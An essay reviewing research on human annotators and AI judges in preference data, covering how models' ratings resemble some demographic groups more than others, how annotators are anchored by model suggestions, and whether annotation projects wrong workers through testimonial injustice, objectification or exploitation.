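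An AI judge can recognise the same qualities that people do and still weigh them differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 models and seven people compared two replies. Every model and person who expressed a view found A warmer and more persuasive, and B more direct. The models favoured A overall by 15 to six, while the people favoured B by four to three. The people were almost evenly split and their copy of A was incomplete, so this case doesn't show that the models were wrong. But a developer who tested only whether a judge could recognise warmth would miss the difference in overall preference.

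*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace an annotator. The test substitutes the model's answers for one person's and checks whether agreement within the panel is at least as high as before. Models passed in almost half of the setups. The paper warns that passing means less when the human annotators barely agreed to begin with, as in most of its preference datasets. It also warns that without correct answers to compare against, nobody can tell whether the model is the better annotator.

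The test also favours annotators who agree with the majority. If the nurse chooses the cautious ibuprofen reply and her two colleagues choose the cheerful one, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. If a model that chooses the cheerful reply replaces her, all three pairs agree, but the panel has lost its only correct answer. Such cases may be rare in a large dataset, but they are the ones in which the nurse had something to tell the designers.

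### Which people do the judges resemble?

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators. The annotators had rated on a five-point scale how intimate, offensive or polite various texts were. Instead of comparing averages, the researchers compared the whole spread of ratings:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the model's ratings must move to match the group's) / 4

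A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. Without being told to take a particular perspective, the models were most similar to white and college-educated annotators. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, similarity to white annotators was on average 0.089 higher than similarity to Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Annotators' gender made almost no difference.

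*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of what is reasonable in law. Models answered more like older, white and more educated people, and here also more like men, although the differences on individual questions were often small.

A developer might try to correct for this by telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this had little average effect on instruction-tuned models, but only because it moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, and the two effects cancelled out. The problem was worst for offensiveness, and it grew when the prompt combined two attributes, such as race and age.

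In one of their examples, four men and four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one gave it the middle rating and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which misses the disagreement among the women. The instruction raised the model's similarity to the women, by the formula above, from 0.64 to 0.67. The corresponding instruction for men raised its similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91. With so few raters, this example can only illustrate the method. The texts had about six ratings each, so the comparisons depend on averaging over many texts.

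Even an accurate simulation would be closer to a poll than to asking a person. As with jury learning, people cannot correct the answers the model gives on their behalf. Jury learning at least starts from particular individuals' past ratings, while a demographic profile represents anyone who fits it.

### Does a suggested label influence the person checking it?

Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having people verify a model's labels instead of producing their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tests how this affects annotators' answers. The researchers hired 410 annotators to identify themes in quotes from community discussions. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotes about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes, with five people for each quote. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's in one of three layouts.

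| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The accuracy score, F1, reflects both how many of the model's labels people accepted and how many of people's labels the model found. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but they looked much more accurate when compared with labels from people they had influenced. The number of quotes labelled as "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19. The suggestions saved no time, though people who saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

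This doesn't show that people abandoned correct answers, because the task had no independent standard of correctness. The suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked. People failed the attention checks about equally often with and without suggestions. But the developer can't treat annotators' agreement with a model's label as independent confirmation when the annotators have already seen that label.

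In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions they had to apply. People who were more sceptical about AI were more accurate, and offering a bonus to the top 10% had no consistent effect.

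Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how accurate people would have been without them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study that compared people with and without suggestions from a model and found that wrong suggestions can lower their accuracy.

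*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a much weaker effect. Agreement fell only slightly when two annotators worked without a model's labels, and the work took about 50% longer. Two annotators are too few to outweigh the larger experiments, but the time saved explains why developers show annotators a model's labels.

These experiments affect how much reassurance a human check offers. *DOCKET* (2026), which tests AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, used models to produce every label. One of the researchers checked a sample and upheld 97 of the 102 labels they felt able to judge. As the paper acknowledges, the checker saw each label before forming a judgement, so someone labelling from scratch might have disagreed more often.

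A simple way to keep annotators' judgements independent is to have them answer before they see the model's label, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). This probably saves less time than showing them the label first, but the model can still help them notice things they missed. In that project, it correctly identified the writer of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian after annotators had overlooked the clue. Disagreements can also be informative. If a nurse chooses the more cautious of two replies and then sees that the model chose the other, the developer has a good reason to ask her why.

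### When annotators use chatbots themselves

A developer may also pay for human judgements and receive a model's. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a task summarising medical abstracts had used a language model. An overlapping team later estimated about 30%, and the rate fell by roughly half when they asked people not to use a model and made copying and pasting harder. Both estimates are for writing tasks, so the rate for comparing replies could be higher or lower.

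If 30% of annotators relied on the same chatbot, about 22% of random three-person panels would include at least two of them, who could outvote the third member. These annotators would also tend to agree with each other and repeat their answers consistently, so the usual quality checks might rate them highly.

An annotator who consults a chatbot can still be an informant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* allowed its annotators to do this. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug and then makes up her own mind is using it much like a reference book. If she pastes in the two replies she was asked to compare and copies the chatbot's verdict, the developer is paying human rates for a label from an AI model he didn't choose.

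### Writing the criteria for a judge

An expert may have more influence when she writes the criteria that an AI judge applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer training methods in which a model scores replies against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that some health projects already use criteria written by experts. The nurse's criterion about asking which tablets the user takes could then affect every relevant reply the judge scores, and the designers could credit her for it.

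The AI judge still has to interpret what the nurse wrote. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, when experts said an answer failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. But the judges were stricter than the experts about when an answer met one, probably because the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently. Suppose a reply tells the user to check his tablets with a pharmacist. The nurse might decide that this meets her criterion, while a strict judge might not. She can correct the judge only if the developer shows her some of its verdicts and lets her revise what she wrote. Otherwise the judge may apply her wording to thousands of replies in a way she never intended.

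## Are annotators wronged when they are treated only as sources of labels?

A developer who ignores what a nurse knows about ibuprofen may end up with a worse chatbot. It doesn't follow that the developer also wrongs the nurse, since people often ignore each other's knowledge without doing anything wrong. Philosophers have described three wrongs that might apply here: testimonial injustice, objectification and epistemic exploitation. Each has its own conditions, and an ordinary annotation project may meet none of them.

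### Can an agreement filter be prejudiced?

Many projects reject answers that differ from the gold labels and drop annotators who give too many such answers. This is testimonial injustice only if prejudice about an annotator's identity leads the developer to give her less credibility than she deserves.

A filter can easily give someone too little credibility. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, express this as the gap between how reliable a speaker is and how much credibility she receives:

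deficit = | reliability − credibility |

Suppose the nurse gets 90 of 100 medical items right, but the gold labels are wrong on 30 of those 90 and right on the ten she misses. She scores 60%, so her deficit is 0.3. A colleague who shares the designers' misconceptions might be right on only 60 items and score 90%. The formula gives him 0.3 as well, although he has too much credibility. Quaresmini and colleagues leave such excesses for later work, but they point out that when attention is scarce, one person's excess can cause another's deficit, as it would if the project had one place left and gave it to him instead of the nurse.

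Prejudice is harder to establish, because a program that compares two columns of answers has no stereotypes or emotions. Quaresmini and colleagues count deficits as injustice only when they are systematic and reflect prejudice about identity. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, explains that on Fricker's account, a stereotype is prejudicial if the person who holds it would keep it despite contrary evidence, often because of emotional investment in it.

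The people who set up the program may have both. Suppose a designer believes that members of some group are always looking for insults, and therefore marks a comment about them as harmless. An annotator from that group who marks it as offensive loses credibility because of the designer's prejudice, even though he never learns who she is. A designer might also exclude workers from a whole country because he assumes they cheat, regardless of their record. Both cases meet Fricker's condition.

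Unequal results alone do not show that a filter's designers are prejudiced. As the DICES results suggest, a filter could remove more people from one ethnic group than another even if nobody intended it. The designers might then notice this, check the rejected answers and find that many were right. They are prejudiced if they keep the filter because they still think those people are careless. If they keep it because a better one would cost more, they may be treating annotators unfairly, but not out of prejudice.

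Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Crawford argues that a prejudiced hearer wrongs a speaker because he could not justify his response to her, since she could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Crawford applies this test only to prejudice, but we can also use it to think about whether a filter is unfair. An annotator could hardly object to the principle "We will reject answers that misapply the policy we asked you to apply," but she could reasonably object to "We will ask you what is true, withhold your pay if we disagree, and never look at your reasons."

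The strength of her objection depends on how much work the alternative would take. If she answers 200 gold items a week and disputes 5% of them, someone has to read ten short explanations, which might take half an hour. For 100 annotators, that would be 50 hours, although many would dispute the same items. Careless workers might also dispute everything, so a developer could reasonably limit appeals, though allowing none would be harder to justify.

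A record of rejected answers may not show how often annotators hold back what they know. Quaresmini and colleagues discuss a wrong that the philosopher Kristie Dotson called testimonial smothering, in which a speaker withholds testimony because she expects a hostile response. If the nurse chooses the cheerful ibuprofen reply because she guesses it matches the gold label, the developer's records show only agreement.

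The people with the strongest complaint of this kind may be those who were never recruited as annotators. Coyne notes that groups can suffer epistemic injustice when a community leaves them out of judgements about objective facts, such as what causes harm. A project that recruits no one who stammers never asks for their testimony about the joke in the best man's speech, so it excludes them rather than discounting what they say.

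### Is it wrong to use people merely as sources?

The objectification charge could apply even when a developer accepts every label an annotator gives, if he treats her merely as something that produces labels. But Fricker objects to such treatment only when it undermines someone's general status as a knower. A developer who screens annotators for good judgement and then pays them to use it isn't denying that they can know things.

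McGlynn's wider account, which includes treating people as tools or as interchangeable, covers annotation much more easily. Crawford replies that neither is obviously wrong in itself. People with an urgent question often care about what someone says only as far as it helps them answer it. A police officer who asks a crowd which way a car went uses the bystanders as tools and would be satisfied with an answer from any of them. If that is harmless, critics need to explain how annotation differs.

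One difference is that the officer asks the bystanders one question and they go back to lives in which other people listen to them, while an annotator may spend years answering questions for companies that never answer hers. But OpenAI's researchers did answer the InstructGPT annotators' questions, and Anthropic's researchers acted on crowdworkers' complaints about pay, so those annotators were not treated merely as sources of labels.

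A better reason for complaint is that some projects treat annotators as knowers only when they are wrong. McGlynn's rivals call this partial recognition "othering". Such a project penalises the nurse for a mistake because she should have known better, but has no procedure for items she understood better than the designers did. If the developer holds her responsible for her judgement, as he would not hold an instrument, he should have some way to find out when it is better than his.

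It is unclear how many annotators see their work as telling anyone anything. Coyne calls for interviews about what the work is like for annotators. If most think of it as sorting, many would probably not feel that the developer had failed to listen to them, though they might still object to the pay.

### Are annotators research subjects or research staff?

Research ethicists have had to answer a similar question about who counts as a research subject, because subjects have protections that research staff don't. In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule define a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Researchers have to submit research on human subjects to an ethics committee, even if the committee only confirms that it is exempt from full review.

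In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) found that universities differ on what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College's committee says that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count, because the questions are about the menus, not the students. Loyola University's committee counts any published research that involves interacting with people through surveys, interviews or similar methods. Few researchers seem to have asked their committees. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading conferences on language processing between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

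Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* a worker from information that comes *from* her. Researchers who pay two groups of crowdworkers differently to see which writes better questions are studying the workers, whereas researchers who pay someone to mark the nouns in a text are studying the text. Researchers sometimes mark the nouns themselves, and the same task should be classified in the same way whoever does it, so either both the crowdworker and the researcher are research subjects or neither is. Researchers who label their own data aren't experimenting on themselves, and if supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every laboratory would be one. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers who label data are best understood as extra research labour.

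This makes annotators look more like colleagues than objects, but a researcher who dislikes a category can change it, while an annotator doing the same task usually can't. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that prior agreements may give people different entitlements even when they do the same activity. Calling annotators part of the team therefore doesn't settle how much say they should have.

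Preference judgements are also harder to classify as information about the item or the annotator than judgements about nouns. "A over B" is information about A if it means that A follows the guidelines, but it is also information about the annotator if it means that she likes A. A developer who uses annotators to learn what a community thinks is therefore closer to studying them than one who has them apply his own policy. Whether annotators are being studied can also change after the work is done. Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and someone could later use the same kind of record to study which workers are good at writing offensive messages.

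Kaushik and colleagues found a loophole in the rule on ethics review. One team can collect data from crowdworkers and release it with anonymous worker numbers, and a second team can analyse the workers without contacting them. In 2019, for example, researchers used published datasets to train models that predicted which crowdworker had written a text. Ethics review may not be required for either team, although a single team that did both would need it. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the rule to researchers who release such data and having committees look at related studies together.

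They don't recommend calling all crowdworkers human subjects. They think employment and workplace safety rules are the right protection against the risks to workers who aren't being studied. Even a broader definition of "human subject" would do little for many annotators, because the Common Rule binds only institutions that accept federal money or agree to follow it.

### When does paid annotation become exploitation?

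The exploitation charge assumes that the developer does use what annotators know. The philosopher Nora Berenstain introduced the term "epistemic exploitation" in 2016 for cases in which privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. Concept Cartography's glossary entry *epistemic exploitation* lists her definition alongside later ones. Gaile Pohlhaus describes it as coercively extracting someone's work as a knower in the service of others. Carla Fehr and Janet Minji Jones require only that one party gain from another's knowledge and social position in a way that sets back that person's interests, and they don't mention coercion.

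Paying someone a fair wage to compare two replies about ibuprofen doesn't meet any of these definitions. A project would meet Berenstain's definition if it hired people to label comments and then required those from a targeted group to explain, without extra pay, why each slur hurt. If they couldn't afford to refuse, it would meet Pohlhaus's too. Paying the same people well to write the guidelines would not be exploitation if they had a real chance to say no, even though the work draws on the same knowledge.

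Pohlhaus also calls people's inclusion in a system exploitative when it takes their work "solely for the benefit of others". A wage is a benefit, so this wouldn't normally apply to a paid job, but it would if the wage never came. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, list rejected work among several forms of wage theft in data work. If a requester rejects a nurse's label, refuses to pay for it and trains on it anyway, he has taken work from her that he evidently values.

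On Fehr and Jones's definition, a large profit for the developer isn't enough either, because the arrangement also has to harm the annotator. A nurse who earns $60 an hour for judgements worth $600 to a developer may have a case for higher pay, but the arrangement has advanced her interests. Someone who develops lasting psychological problems from labelling violent images has a much stronger complaint.

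### Does agreeing to the job settle the matter?

Developers can reply that annotators agree to a paid task. Pollsters and experimental psychologists also turn people's answers into data, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs respondents who have agreed to it.

The comparison with poll respondents and volunteers in university experiments is good for a project that pays the same whatever people answer, as Community Alignment did, but weaker where pay depends on the answer. This is because a poll respondent doesn't lose her fee or her chance to take part in future polls for having an unusual opinion. Volunteers in university experiments also usually have an ethics committee to protect them, which most annotators don't.

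Critics add that many data workers have little choice. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika report that outsourcing firms recruit refugees with few other options and, in Kenya, people living in slums. Some migrants in Germany have residence permits tied to their contracts, so quitting a bad job could force them to leave the country. One worker's confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing her job even to her psychotherapist. She told the therapist that she worked for a call centre, which made the therapy ineffective.

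These accounts show that signing a contract doesn't always amount to free agreement. But they come from workers who joined a campaigning research project, many of whom moderated violent content, so they can't show how common such pressure is among people who compare chatbot replies. A nurse who annotates in the evenings for extra money can refuse much more easily than a refugee with no other income, so the argument that annotators consented is stronger for the nurse.

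Consent is also a much better answer to the charge of objectification than to that of testimonial injustice. It largely answers the first, since people may agree to let others use them for a limited purpose. But a witness who agrees to testify hasn't agreed to let the court disbelieve her because of her race.

### What if the developer never wanted her opinion?

A developer may want annotators only to apply his own standards, and an annotator who applies his policy on tone has no grounds for complaint if he corrects her. But he needs to tell her that this is the job. If he asks her which reply is better and then marks her answer against a policy she hasn't seen, he is penalising her for giving the opinion he asked for.

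The developer also needs to tell the public about his filter. If he advertises that his chatbot reflects "human values", he can't defend the filter by saying that he only wanted the chatbot to reflect his own. Coyne compares this kind of misattribution to what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". The advertisement misleads users and uses the annotators' authority to support decisions they didn't make.

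Another reply is that annotators often have no view, so the developer has nothing to ignore. This is plausible for trivial items such as greetings. But a developer who offers only two buttons can't tell which clicks reflect a view, so he can't assume that the clicks he discards don't reflect one. An annotator may also have no view on one subject but know a lot about another. If the nurse clicks at random on wedding speeches, a developer has good reason to discard those clicks, but not her judgements about medicines.

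Defenders of the label-source view have a better argument, which is about blame. If a developer treats annotators as informants and his chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, he can excuse himself by saying that he believed the nurses who worked as his annotators.

Critics can accept the worry and keep their position, because believing someone doesn't make her responsible for every use of what she said. A newspaper that relies on a source is still responsible for what it prints. The nurse is responsible for judging honestly and with reasonable care. When she said that A was better than B, she didn't say that A was safe or approve whatever the trained model writes about other drugs. A developer who keeps her written reasons would find it harder to claim that she approved those outputs.

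### Who gets credit and control?

People who contribute to AI systems receive very different amounts of recognition. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert-written questions for AI models, offered its question writers authorship, while annotators who compare replies usually remain anonymous. There is some basis for this difference, since others can read a question and trace it to its writer, while an annotator's choice is added to a total with thousands of others.

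This reason doesn't apply to annotators who contribute more than clicks. If the nurse's criterion about asking which tablets a user takes becomes part of the guidelines, the developer could credit her as easily as he could credit a question writer. Quaresmini and colleagues list a wrong called epistemic appropriation, in which dominant people take ideas from a marginalised community and those who had the ideas get neither the credit nor the benefits. The nurse may not belong to such a community, but an annotator who explains her own community's slang for a safety guideline might.

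The Data Workers' Inquiry gave workers control over research as well as credit for it. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 data workers in ten countries investigated their own workplaces for the project. Sachenbacher, in *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, now puts the number of countries at 13. According to Miceli and colleagues, the workers chose their research questions, interviewed co-workers, managed a budget and decided how to present the results. They produced 21 works, including podcasts, comics and an animated film, and kept authorship and ownership of them. The project paid €35 an hour, about what an entry-level researcher earns at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours of work, or €1,750 to €2,450 each.

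Their knowledge led to action as well as publications. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women who had worked for the outsourcing company Sama and learned that some workers were stranded in the city after losing their jobs. The project helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get passports and travel home.

Recognition can also be dangerous. Three moderators of Facebook and Instagram content in Germany made a podcast that named their employer and Meta, although they had signed confidentiality agreements. They used pseudonyms, disguised their voices and spoke German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan worker, published under her own name but did not name the platforms she worked for. Naming every annotator would therefore harm some of them, so it is better to let each one decide.

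The Inquiry has limits as a model for annotation projects. It recruited only workers who were already involved in organising, partly because they would know how to handle the risks, so its findings don't represent data workers in general. It also asked them about their working conditions, which they know well, so it doesn't show that they know better than designers which chatbot reply is correct.

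Even in this project, the organisers had to decide how far to listen to the workers. Sachenbacher describes the project in openly Marxist terms and calls the workers "epistemic agents" rather than passive objects of research. One worker, however, supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism. Miceli and colleagues report this and ask whether they had assumed that workers would share the project's politics. They also worry that editing the workers' narratives for clarity could dilute what the workers wanted to say. A designer who rewrites an annotator's criterion also risks diluting what she meant, and usually doesn't show her the result.

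### Which practices do the charges reach?

The table applies the charges to some practices that a project might adopt.

| Practice | Charge that applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers against a policy the annotator knows she is applying | None | The developer asked for his own standard |
| Giving each pair to any qualified worker, with fair pay and someone who answers questions | None | The use is limited and she can respond |
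| Excluding people from one country because the designers assume they cheat | Testimonial injustice | Prejudice lowers their credibility |
| Marking answers against gold labels that express a prejudice about the annotator's group | Testimonial injustice | The filter repeats the designer's prejudice |
| Penalising factual answers with no chance to give reasons | Objectification, on a wide account | The developer treats her as a knower only when he thinks she is wrong |
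| Requiring unpaid explanations of slurs from people who can't afford to refuse | Exploitation | The developer extracts knowledge under pressure |
| Training on labels that the developer refused to pay for | Exploitation | Only the developer benefits |

Developers who want to treat annotators fairly need to know which complaint they are addressing, because the remedies differ. Better pay would help with the last two practices, but the nurse could earn $90 an hour and still have no way to report a wrong gold label. An appeals procedure would solve that problem, but it would not help a worker whose residence permit depends on her job.
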